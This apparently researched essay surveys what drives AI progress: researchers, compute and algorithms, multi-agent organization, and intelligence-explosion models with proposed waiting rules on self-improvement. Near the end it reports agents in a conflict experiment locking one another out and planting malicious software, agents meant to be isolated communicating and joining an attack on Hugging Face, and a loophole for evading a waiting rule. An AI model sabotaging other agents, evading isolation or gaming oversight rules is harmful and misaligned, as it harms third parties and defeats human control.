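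The transformer relied on "attention", a way for a network to pick out the relevant parts of its input, which Bengio and two colleagues had applied to translation in 2014. A month before the transformer paper, researchers at Facebook had published another translation system that avoided reading word by word. Losing any one of Google's eight authors would probably have delayed the transformer by months. If Google had not worked on it at all, someone else might have needed another year or two to develop it.

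Reasoning models arrived even closer together. Developers train these models to work through a problem in many written steps before answering, and reward them when the final answer is correct. OpenAI previewed the first prominent one, o1, in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. A newsletter listed in *Open-weight models*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, described R1 as rivalling o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. xAI's Grok-3 mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed in February 2025, according to release dates collected by Epoch AI.

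OpenAI had shown its rivals that the approach worked, so these discoveries were not fully independent. But OpenAI kept the details secret, and its rivals still needed only about five months. Without OpenAI, reasoning models would probably have arrived less than a year later than they did.

Universities now produce very few leading models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 87 notable models from industry in 2025, or 91.6 per cent of the total, and one from academia. OpenAI made 19 of the industry models and Google 12. The list is hand-picked and leaves out ideas that never became a notable model, so it understates what universities contribute. But researchers are also moving to industry. Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, describes friends and colleagues leaving posts at Stanford and other universities for AI companies.

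The leading companies don't stay far ahead of everyone else. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lagged the best closed models by an average of four months between January and May 2026, according to Epoch AI. It later published estimates of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning (September) and six to seven months in cybersecurity (October). A British government institute put the cybersecurity gap at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

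Losing a leading company could delay AI by more than seven months, because the followers learn from the leaders, sometimes by training on their models' answers, and might advance more slowly with nobody to follow. But several closed developers are close to the front, and any of them could take the lead.

### Computing power and better algorithms

Developers can improve a model by training it with more computing power (compute) or by finding ways to get the same performance from less. *From AGI to ASI* estimates that compute per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year and spending about 2.5-fold, so that the compute used in the largest training runs has roughly quadrupled each year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts recent growth at about fivefold a year.

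Estimates of algorithmic progress vary much more. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study of 231 language models in which the compute needed to reach a given performance halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold gain each year. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho's best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure lies between twofold and fiftyfold.

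Because the two kinds of progress multiply each other, their shares have to be worked out with logarithms. With fourfold growth in compute and a 2.7-fold gain from algorithms:

compute's share = ln 4 / (ln 4 + ln 2.7) ≈ 58 per cent

With Ho's tenfold gain, the share falls to 38 per cent. Existing estimates therefore can't even settle which contributed more.

They may also give algorithms credit for what compute did. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small transformers and LSTMs at several sizes. To reach an easy performance target, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer, and to reach a harder one it needed 29 times as much. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. Extending the trend to the training budgets of 2023 gives these savings over the older methods:

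| Improvement | Saving in compute at 2023 scale | Share of the total, on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing LSTMs with transformers | 352-fold | 72% |
| A better balance between model size and training data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Everything else they included | 2.6-fold | 12% |

The first two savings depend on scale. For small models, all the improvements together come to less than 100-fold, even with estimates for better data included, compared with about 3,400-fold at the largest scale. A company with a huge computing budget therefore gained far more from the same published ideas than a university did. The exact figures are unreliable because the 2023 computing budgets were more than 100,000 times the size of the largest LSTM experiments.

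The 352-fold saving in compute also gives a rough estimate of how much time the transformer saved. If compute grows fourfold a year, a 352-fold increase takes about 4.2 years. A world that still had only LSTMs in 2023 would have been about four years behind, or more if the worse results had put investors off. This estimate assumes that nobody found the transformer or anything like it. Losing only the team that found it would probably have caused a much shorter delay.

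*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) interprets these results differently. Researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they were working at large scale. If compute stopped growing, they might look for and find methods that get more out of small training runs.

Better data is the other possible explanation. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026), Patel and Han combined model designs and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. At their largest scale, newer data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, while newer designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. They caution that their models were tiny and that data quality may matter less for large ones. They also think new designs mattered mainly because they made large amounts of compute usable at all, which fits what Gundlach and colleagues found.

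Compute seems to matter most at the frontier. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 language models released between late 2022 and early 2025 and attributed 80 to 90 per cent of the best models' performance to compute. Algorithmic progress shared across the field cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 7.5, while the compute used for the top models rose almost 5,000-fold.

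That last figure looks too high. Fivefold growth each year would give less than a 60-fold increase over the period. Their top model for the first year was Meta's Llama 2 70B, although OpenAI had released the stronger GPT-4 months earlier, so their starting point was probably too low. Compute could still be the largest factor, but its lead over algorithms is probably smaller than they suggest.

Ideas still mattered, because the transformer made it worthwhile to buy so much compute. Recognizing some of them also took money. OpenAI's 2020 advice on balancing model size and data was wrong partly because it came from experiments with small models. DeepMind corrected it in 2022 after training more than 400 models, which hardly any university could have afforded.

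### What companies pay for individuals

Companies pay huge sums for a few people, which may seem odd if compute matters so much. In the summer of 2025, Meta tried to hire researchers from its rivals with offers that reportedly exceeded $100 million. *The New York Times* reported that one 24-year-old was offered about $250 million over four years. Investors have also bet on individuals. Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, has raised $3 billion although the public knows little else about it, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025).

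The more a company spends on compute, the more reason it has to pay researchers well. If a company spends $5 billion a year on compute and one researcher's judgement makes it 2 per cent more productive, that researcher is worth $100 million a year. The same person would be worth much less to a company with a tenth of the chips. Models differ in efficiency by much more than 2 per cent. Mertens and colleagues report that, even after allowing for a model's developer and release date, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of their compute as those at the 10th. They suggest experimentation, specialization and fine-tuning as possible reasons. Researchers' judgement may explain some of the difference, but they didn't measure it.

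But the offers measure what a researcher is worth to one company, and some of that company's gain is a rival's loss. A researcher who moves from OpenAI to Meta brings knowledge of what OpenAI has tried, which helps Meta catch up without adding to what the field as a whole knows. The offers also depend on what executives believe a researcher is worth, and executives can overpay.

Sutskever calls 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and expects another age of research from 2026, though he has a research company to promote. If he is right, individual judgement will become more valuable.

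Meta's results give some support to the view that individuals set the pace. Its Llama 4 models disappointed many users in 2025, but in April 2026 it released Muse Spark, which scored 155 on Epoch AI's index of overall capability, one point below OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from a month earlier. Meta also spent tens of billions of dollars on data centres in the meantime, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the people it hired.

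## Whether groups of AI agents gain from culture and organization

Companies now run AI models in groups, with dozens of agents sharing files and messages. Researchers can therefore ask whether a group of agents achieves more than its members could alone, as Derex and Boyd asked about people building totem poles. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, an essay by James Evans, Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, predicts that AI will gain enormously from social organization, because every earlier leap in intelligence came from a new form of it. On this account, primates became more intelligent as their groups grew. Language then let knowledge accumulate without each person rediscovering it, and writing, law and bureaucracy created systems that did more than their members understood. A Sumerian scribe, for example, could keep the grain accounts without knowing what they did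 for the economy. The essay argues that the next leap will come from billions of people working with even more AI agents, not from one machine that improves itself.

This history leaves out the role of individual minds. As Yudkowsky points out, no number of chimpanzees would have invented writing, so at least one of those leaps needed better brains first. A bigger problem is that people couldn't enlarge their own brains or copy their best thinkers, so most improvements had to come from how they learned and worked together. AI developers can enlarge and copy their models, so the human past is a weak guide to what will help machines most.

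### Models as stores of culture

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) take the social view further and argue that large models belong in the same category as writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, and are not intelligent agents. A market price condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know into one number, which people can act on without understanding the supply chain behind it. A language model similarly condenses an enormous amount of human writing into something people can question. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is drawing on what thousands of earlier applicants wrote.

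The comparison explains where models get their abilities better than it explains what they do with them. Farrell and colleagues accept that culture depends on individuals who can form new beliefs and revise them as evidence comes in, and in early 2025 they thought AI systems were very far from doing so. Since then, AI systems have refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how hard some logic problems are, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). They have also proved a long-open conjecture about quantum computing, as Scott Aaronson reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026). Library catalogues do not produce results like these. *AI as Social Technology*, a follow-up essay, still rejects the idea that these models are on their way to acting from motives of their own. That may be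 right, but a system doesn't need its own motives to add to what people know.

### Copying a model and teaching a child

A thousand engineers must each be educated separately, whereas a developer pays to train a model once and then only for the hardware that each copy runs on. The table compares people with AI models, drawing mostly on a list of the advantages of digital intelligence in *From AGI to ASI*.

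| | People | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Passing on skill | Years of teaching for each learner, with losses | An exact copy, including its memory |
| Memory | Small working memory, and people forget | Can already memorize large parts of the internet |
| Communication | Speech and reading | Can take in several books in seconds |
| Lifespan | Unwritten skill dies with its owner | Owners can stop, store, restart and move a model |
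| Variety | Different genes, upbringing and experience | Copies differ only in their instructions, tools, context and chance |

Copying AI agents would prevent some of the losses of knowledge that shaped human culture. For example, a single stored copy of a kayak builder would have preserved the Polar Inuit's ability to make kayaks. Copying would also reduce the burden of knowledge, since a new copy starts with everything the old one knew.

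In practice the advantage is smaller than it looks. Models don't learn permanently while people use them, so what one copy learns on the job reaches the others only through written notes or later training. Agents can also learn only so much from each other's logs, which record the results of the choices an agent made but not what would have happened if it had chosen differently.

Turnover can also help a group. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture in animals, humans and machines* (Whiten, Biro and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which two pigeons flew home together many times. The researchers then replaced one of them with a bird that didn't know the way, and after more flights they replaced the more experienced bird. The routes became straighter as the pairs changed, so the newcomers must have kept what the old birds knew while helping to improve it.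 Pigeons are very different from scientists, but something similar happened when star scientists died and outsiders brought new ideas to their subfields. A group of AI copies that never die gets newcomers only if somebody decides to add them.

There is also an economic reason to think machines need culture less than people do. Suppose a population needs 100 units of knowledge, and the resources a brain uses rise with the square of what it learns. One brain that learned everything would use 100² = 10,000 units of resources. A hundred brains that each discovered one unit of knowledge and used two more units of capacity to learn from others would use only 100 × 3² = 900, so evolution should favour animals that learn from one another. But if resource use rises only in proportion to what a brain learns, the single brain uses 100 units and the hundred brains use 300. It is then more efficient to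 put everything in one mind and skip the social learning.

AI is not obviously in the second situation. Developers usually enlarge a model and its training data together, and doubling both roughly quadruples the computation needed for training. But one training run serves every copy of the model, whereas each human brain has to be grown and fed separately. So one model can hold what a great many people have learned, as today's models already do. A single running copy still can't gather experience in a thousand places at once, so a thousand experiments require either a thousand copies or a very long time, and something has to combine the results.

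### The group route to superintelligence

To count as superintelligence in *From AGI to ASI*, a system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem. One way to reach that level would be to combine many systems that are each about as capable as one person.

AI agents might form an automated company in which each specializes in part of the work, or trade services in a market where prices would guide them to the most valuable tasks. Alternatively, one coordinator might direct all the others. A human chief executive can't talk to every employee of a large company, so large companies need layers of managers, who pass on only part of what they know. An AI chief executive could exchange messages with the whole workforce and might need far fewer layers.

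Such a group could also improve over time. If specialists use fewer resources than generalists, the group can use the savings to run more agents, which allows narrower specialties and further savings. Human societies grew more capable partly in this way. Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had also had to farm or hunt for his food, even if he had owned many physics books.

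Specialization is the weak point, because the specialists in today's AI teams are usually one general model given different instructions. *From AGI to ASI* acknowledges that the gains often come from working in parallel rather than from specialization. It leaves open how much a group of near-identical models can benefit from anything besides parallel work.

### A conversation inside one model

In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) looked for social organization inside single models. They gave 8,262 problems to two reasoning models and several ordinary ones, then had another AI model mark questions and answers, changes of perspective and internal disagreements in the written reasoning. The reasoning models produced these far more often, even after the researchers adjusted for their longer answers.

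The researchers tested whether this helps by altering the internal activity of a small reasoning model while it solved arithmetic puzzles. A typical puzzle is to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, which can be done with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. When they strengthened a pattern of activity that goes with conversational expressions of surprise, such as "Oh!", accuracy rose from 27.1 to 54.8 per cent. When they pushed the pattern in the opposite direction, accuracy fell to 23.8 per cent.

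They also trained small models on solutions written either as dialogues or in a single voice, and then rewarded the models for correct answers. After 40 steps of this training, the model that had seen dialogues solved about 38 per cent of the puzzles, compared with 28 per cent for the model that had seen single-voice solutions. The gap was wider with a second type of model, at 40 per cent against 18 per cent after 150 steps. A model that had seen neither kind of example developed conversational habits without being rewarded for them, and eventually caught up with the dialogue-trained model of its type.

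"Society" overstates what the study found. All the voices come from one set of weights, and the stronger surprise signal also made the model check its answers much more often, which a person thinking alone can do too. Kim and colleagues take no position on whether the models simulate a group or a single mind holding a conversation. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, which shares two authors with the study, treats the result as a sign that robust reasoning is social even within one mind. The study is better evidence that self-criticism helps a model reason than that several agents will outperform one.

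### When a team beats one agent

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, by a different group (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), compared teams with single agents directly. It tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, alone and in four kinds of team. In one, the agents worked separately and the system simply joined their answers together. In the other three, the agents had a coordinator, debated as equals, or did both. Across six sets of tasks, this made 260 combinations. Teams and single agents had the same limit on total steps, so a team couldn't win just by taking more of them.

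| Task | One agent | Best kind of team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | 34.7% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% |

Financial analysis divides easily because several agents can study different sources at once, whereas the steps of the Minecraft tasks have to be done in order. To make a piece of wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. In a team, one agent researched the recipe, a second checked supplies that everyone could already see, and a third did the only useful part. The team used much of its budget on messages. The worst kind of team, whose members worked separately, scored only 17 per cent.

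Checking one another's work helped, though less than one might conclude from the study's largest figures. Teams' failure rates were typically only 1.1 to 1.3 times a single agent's. The larger figures, 17.2-fold multiplication of errors for teams without a check and 4.4-fold for teams with a coordinator, come from a measure based on the extra work that coordination failures caused.

Adding agents tended to make results worse once a single agent could complete more than about 45 per cent of the tasks. The models tested date from 2025, and newer ones pass that mark on many more tasks, so teams may now be useful for fewer of them, though people also give newer models harder work. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) describes a similar pattern in earlier research, where the gains from adding agents level off or reverse because of duplicated output, too little variety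 and the effort of coordination. Its title refers to Fred Brooks's book about human programmers, in which he warned that adding people to a late software project makes it later.

### Sharing without instructions

*Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues, November 2026) tested newer models on a task where sharing ought to help. The researchers included Muthukrishna, who co-developed the theory of the collective brain. In each group, five copies of a model each had to predict the outputs of eight hidden mathematical functions and could test each function at only eight points. All five had the same functions, but nobody told them so. Some groups had a message board but no instructions to use it.

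The score for each function was:

score = 1 / (1 + average squared error)

Only three of the 13 models gained much from the board. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra improved by 0.113 and 0.104. Google's Gemini 4 Argon rose from 0.629 to 0.943, equivalent to cutting its error from about 0.59 to 0.06.

Ability alone doesn't explain the difference. Argon scored below Sol and Astra when it worked alone, and only slightly above Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which hardly gained at all. The models used the board differently. In one run, Argon agents asked one another to hold their tests until they had agreed who would test what, while Astra agents first shared results after using seven of their eight tests. Fable agents mostly posted summaries after they had finished, and other agents rarely read them. Systems of similar individual ability got very different results from the same opportunity,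 which makes this one of the clearest examples of organization as a source of variation.

This doesn't show that five agents are better than one. By pooling their tests, the five could have up to 40 observations of each function instead of eight. The most useful comparison would have been a single agent with all 40, but the experiment didn't include one. When each agent had 32 tests of its own, the benefit of the board largely disappeared. The groups may therefore have been compensating for a limit on tests that their owner could have lifted. In real research, such a limit is often unavoidable because no single agent can run every experiment.

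Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a more practical test, in which 45 agents shared a forum and looked for security flaws in 15 open-source programs. With the stronger of two models, they found 266 flaws while producing 27 million tokens (words or pieces of words), or about ten per million tokens. Agents working separately on assigned sections of code found 21 while producing 6.5 million tokens, or about three per million. But roughly half of the flaws the group found were outside the areas assigned to the separate agents, and excluding those, the two methods did about equally well. Freedom to choose where to search seems to have mattered at least as much as talking on the forum.

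### Whether anything accumulates

Culture requires later agents to build on what earlier ones left behind, so briefly pooling results does not count. In *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems*, Jones and Hauert (2026) studied three agents that had no memory between turns, only messages and a shared store of text that steadily decayed. The agents cooperated, worked out ways to manage the store, and maintained elaborate texts for longer than the decay alone would have allowed. Jones and Hauert compare them to termites, which build by responding to what is already there.

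In *TerraLingua* (2026), a study of simulated agent societies, some populations reused what others had made and built their own institutions. This happened only when pressure from their surroundings, limits on their thinking and shared artefacts reinforced one another. Otherwise the societies collapsed or stopped developing. Both studies suggest that machine culture is possible, but making a discovery takes much more than preserving a story.

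The evidence is mixed on whether sharing information helps AI agents do useful work. Eichhorn and colleagues cite one experiment in which agents told to share their findings beat independent ones, and another in which communication did not reliably help agents program together. In a third, agents could copy one another's files of learned skills. This helped one model find useful skills sooner and let another search less, but neither clearly beat independent learners at the same cost. Eichhorn and colleagues' own groups started afresh in every run, so nothing could accumulate from one run to the next.

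Anthropic also gave swarms of up to 80 agents 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game, but all the games were bad. Agents running older models proposed hundreds of clashing changes and abandoned most of them. Agents running some newer models avoided clashes by hardly touching one another's files. Only agents running Claude Sonnet 5 both shared code and got most of their changes accepted.

Assigning the agents to specialized teams or making one of them chief executive made little difference, while a better model did, which counts against the view that organization is the main thing missing. But job titles are only a small part of an institution, and these swarms apparently had no member that could tell a good game from a bad one. Practice may also make agents better at working together. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicts that developers will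 train models to cooperate instead of relying on elaborate instructions.

### Thirty agents with one idea

Henrich's model of culture depends on learners getting different results, and copies of one AI model differ very little. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their first code branch the same name. When Anthropic asked a swarm to build something impressive and let each agent choose its own project, more than half built either a compiler or a program for drawing realistic light. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures even though they could talk to one another.

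Such conformity can make a majority vote less accurate. Suppose five agents are each right 70 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, a majority of them is right about 84 per cent of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is right 70 per cent of the time, and the other four agents add expense without improving accuracy.

Research could suffer in the same way. Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, report that near-simultaneous discoveries are becoming predictable from how close researchers' fields are. Copies of a model all learned from the same text, so they are even closer together than two chemists who read the same journals. A million copies might independently make many of the same discoveries and overlook the same unfashionable ideas. Farrell and colleagues add that models tend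 to be least accurate about whatever was rare in their training data. They suggest letting models with different perspectives debate one another, which should help if the models really differ.

In *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, a reply to Evans and his colleagues, the network scientist Petter Holme points out that groups can be collectively stupid as well as intelligent. He suggests that the two may now cancel out, so that neither people nor agents will get much further. His example is the diminishing return on academic research, which is weak support because ideas may be getting harder to find. Holme doesn't claim to know which story is true, and he warns against drawing conclusions about AI from human society at all, since AI may soon stop resembling it.

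However, groups of agents can choose badly when information is divided among them, as Anthropic found in an experiment. Groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, while the facts that favoured the right one were each known to only one agent. With most models, the groups chose correctly only 17 to 36 per cent of the time, which is worse than the 50 per cent expected from chance. Groups running the strongest model, Claude Mythos 5, were right about 85 per cent of the time. A single agent that had all the facts was almost always right.

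### Which institutions machines still need

The simplest remedy in that experiment was to get rid of the group, as it often will be in other cases. A model that can hold all the relevant facts doesn't need to consult other models. Machines can probably also do without much of what schools do for people, and without some of the layers of management that exist because human bosses can't read every report. To that extent, they need institutions less than people do. The improvement from older models to Mythos 5 suggests that better minds can also make up for some bad organization.

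Institutions exist partly because people learn slowly and forget, but they also settle disputes between people who want different things. Copying a mind doesn't remove those disputes. Anthropic gave three agents the same program and told each one, without mentioning the others, to convert it into a different programming language. The agents locked one another out and planted malicious software. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of the runs ended in a truce, while most runs with two older models ended by force or never settled. Even a truce doesn't decide which language the program should be in, so someone with authority has to choose. Agents that work for rival companies will face much harder versions of this problem.

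AI agents also need ways of deciding whom to trust. Anthropic notes that reputation, courts and peer review catch lies and protect lone witnesses by changing what people gain from speaking honestly, without making any individual a better judge of the truth. Agents so far have no reputation to lose and no court to appeal to. Their owners also can't assume that agents will organize only when asked. According to Eichhorn and colleagues, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in July 2026, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face.

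AI agents still seem to need institutions, but different ones from those people need. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* proposes building "agent institutions" on the model of a courtroom, which works because the roles of judge, attorney and jury stay the same whoever fills them. When people fill those roles, even a badly designed court has some variety, because the judge and jurors have led different lives. If one company's model filled every role, the judge, attorneys and jury could all miss the same flaw in the evidence. The court's designer would have to add variety deliberately, by using models from several developers, giving them separate evidence, or keeping some seats for people.

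## How fast AI research can speed itself up

If thirty AI agents all choose the same project, their owner pays for thirty researchers and gets little more than the work of one. In one equation from economics, this kind of duplication can determine whether AI research speeds up or slows down once AI systems do it. Charles Jones published the equation in 1995 as part of a theory of economic growth. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) explains how others have applied it to AI and where it can lead them to wrong conclusions.

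### The research equation

Ȧ = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

- *A* is the quality of AI software. The usual measure is efficiency, meaning how much research AI systems can do with a given amount of computing power.
- *Ȧ* is the speed at which *A* rises.
- *L* is the amount of research labour.
- λ captures duplication loss. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers get twice as much done. If λ is 0.5, they get only 1.41 times as much done, because some repeat one another's work or wait for one another's results.
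- β captures the fishing-out effect. If β is 0.6 and the number of researchers stays the same, the percentage growth rate of *A* falls by about a third each time *A* doubles.
- δ is how productive each researcher is, apart from those two effects.

Institutions affect several of these terms. A company raises δ if its reviewers catch mistakes before anyone builds on them. It raises λ if researchers know what their colleagues are already trying. Investors, chip makers and governments influence how much compute the company has, and therefore how many AI researchers it can run.

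Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers AI systems that could replace any remote research worker at a leading AI company. With such systems, research labour is compute (*C*) multiplied by the efficiency of the software:

L = C × A

Substituting this into the first equation gives:

Ȧ = δ × C^λ × A^r, where r = 1 + λ − β

If compute stays constant, each doubling of *A* takes less time than the one before when *r* is above 1, the same time when *r* is exactly 1 (exponential growth), and more time when *r* is below 1. δ and *C* do not appear in *r*. Good management and plenty of chips therefore make a company faster at every stage, but whether its progress accelerates depends on other factors, including duplication.

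Ord points out that this is a model of an efficiency explosion, because it produces more AI researchers but not more intelligent ones. It could therefore underestimate what AI systems would achieve if they also made their successors more intelligent.

### When organization decides the outcome

Suppose two companies have equally capable models and both face β = 0.6. The first coordinates its AI researchers well, so λ is 0.8. At the second, many AI researchers repeat one another's work, so λ is 0.4.

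When *A* doubles, each company has twice as many AI researchers. At the first company, the extra labour multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.8, or 1.74, while harder ideas multiply it by 0.66. The net effect is a 15 per cent rise. At the second company, the extra labour multiplies the growth rate by only 1.32, so it falls by 13 per cent. If the first doubling takes a year at both companies, this is what follows:

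| | λ = 0.8 | λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| *r* | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Length of the tenth doubling | 3.4 months | 3.5 years |
| Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | 5.8 years | 20 years |

In this example, organization alone makes the difference between an explosion and a slowdown. But the values are only illustrative, and λ also depends on the problems themselves, because some have steps that must be done in order however well a team is organized. The experiments with groups of agents did not measure λ, although they found that some models coordinate much better than others.

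Duplication would matter a great deal because there could be so many AI researchers. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. An AI system uses roughly 500,000 tokens on a research task that might take a person a working day. At that rate, 10 trillion tokens would do the daily work of 20 million researchers, though this estimate could be ten times too high or too low.

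Replacing 2,000 human researchers with 20 million equally good AI ones would multiply labour by 10,000. Research would then go about 1,600 times as fast if λ = 0.8, but only 40 times as fast if λ = 0.4. The first figure is too uncertain to take literally, because economists have tested such equations on growth of a few per cent a year, and Chan and colleagues warn that they may fail for extremely large amounts of labour.

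### Estimates from past research

Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, use estimates that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made from the history of three areas of AI research. They define *r* as λ/β, whereas Ord defines it as 1 + λ − β, but progress accelerates under either definition when λ is greater than β. The central estimates of λ/β range from 1.2 to 1.9.

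On average, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling of software quality would take 76 per cent as long as the one before. Chan and colleagues assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace for training efficiency. On that assumption, progress would be ten times as fast as today after about 17 months.

A λ of 1.40 is strange because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles what they get done, which Jones's equation normally rules out. The ratio of λ to β is probably more reliable than either number, because it is easier to estimate from a steady trend in past progress. The conclusion doesn't depend on the strange value. If λ is really 1 and the ratio is right, β is about 0.72 and the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17.

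The uncertainty in the ratio is a bigger problem. In two of the three areas, the 90 per cent range extends below 1, to 0.73 in one and 0.38 in the other, so the data are compatible with a slowdown. The estimates also come from years when compute was growing very quickly, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have required more chips, as with the transformer, whose advantage grew with scale. In that case, Chan and colleagues say, the true ratio would be lower if compute stopped growing.

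Other errors could instead make the estimates too low. Most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's initial training. They also treat a more capable researcher as equivalent to some number of ordinary ones, although a genius may do work that no number of mediocre researchers could. If individual ability matters that much, AI labour would grow faster than these estimates imply.

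### Why generation time matters

Taken literally, an *r* above 1 means *A* becomes infinite on a particular date. Chan and colleagues' averages would put that date about 19 months after the start. Nobody seems to expect this, but asking what would prevent it is a good way to find out what limits the process.

Ord answers that AI systems improve in steps, because a company has to design, train and test a model before that model can help produce the next one. He calls the time each step takes the *generation time*. If it never falls below some minimum, a company can complete only a finite number of steps by any given date. Each step adds a finite amount, however large, so growth can't become infinite in finite time.

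For growth to become infinite, two things have to be true. The gains must eventually exceed every limit, and infinitely many generation times must add up to a finite total. The second is possible. In an example that Ord takes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers double the speed of the computers they run on. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next six months, and so on:

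2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

An endless series of generations can fit into a finite time only if generation time shrinks fast enough. If successive generations take one year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on, the total time grows without limit, even though generation time approaches zero.

Real development can't sustain this pace. Chan and colleagues' averages imply that the tenth doubling of software quality would take only 12 days, while training runs can take three months or more. One long run could produce several doublings at once, but it couldn't use improvements made during the run unless the developers found a way to add them partway through.

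Some rounds of improvement are much shorter than others. Ord says redesigning the tools and instructions around a model can take seconds, improving its initial training takes months, and developing a successor to today's chip-printing machines takes decades. The shortest rounds probably run out of useful improvements soon if nothing else about the model changes. Ord expects progress to speed up as AI shortens the rounds, then settle into very fast exponential growth once they are as short as they can be, and finally level off.

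Progress can be fast even if each generation of AI takes some minimum time. If four 90-day rounds multiplied the efficiency of AI software by 2, 4, 8 and 16, the total gain in a year would be 1,024-fold. Even a steady tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of research into each year. Ord's argument means that we can't assume growth will approach infinity just because each generation improves on the last by more than the one before.

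### Setting the generation time by law

A rule can also set a minimum time for each round of self-improvement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) opposes a pause in AI development but includes a speed limit on self-improvement among five principles for legislation. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggests an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a much more capable model to improve future ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait.

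With a 90-day wait, improvements could go around the loop at most about four times a year, and with a 60-day wait about six times:

365 ÷ 90 ≈ 4 and 365 ÷ 60 ≈ 6

If designing, training and testing each model took another 90 days, there would be only about two rounds a year, however intelligent the models were. Institutions could therefore become the binding constraint on AI progress just by making and enforcing a rule.

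Amodei calls the wait "a control rod", after the rods that slow a nuclear reactor. But the company could continue its research with its previous AI while the new one waited. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, a research group. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by only about four months, because the previous AI was only slightly behind the new one.

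The AI Futures Project reached similar results with its own model. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by 3.5 to 5 months. These are medians with a wide range around them, and both analyses use the same forecasting model, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. But a modest delay seems plausible, because a waiting rule leaves the researchers and chips free to do other work.

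The rule covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid it altogether by making a series of modest improvements and using each one immediately. Seven successive improvements of 10 per cent compound to a 95 per cent gain. An agency could prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that completed its wait, but it would need a measure of capability that companies couldn't easily game. Lifland's figures assume that the wait applies to every small improvement, so this loophole would shorten the delay further.

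Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the wait for its own models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time. Fourteen days would allow up to 26 generations a year, far more than anyone is likely to complete, so for now it barely limits the pace. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls it grossly inadequate. If AI needed six more generations to become dangerous, the six waits would total 84 days. Lifland is less critical and sees value in practising the technique.

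### Forecasts that disagree

Chan and colleagues think AI systems will do most AI research within a few years, and possibly all of it. They extend recent trends to suggest that by mid-2028 AI could complete research projects lasting several months. They think the evidence is strong enough for governments to prepare for an explosion, though they don't predict that one will follow.

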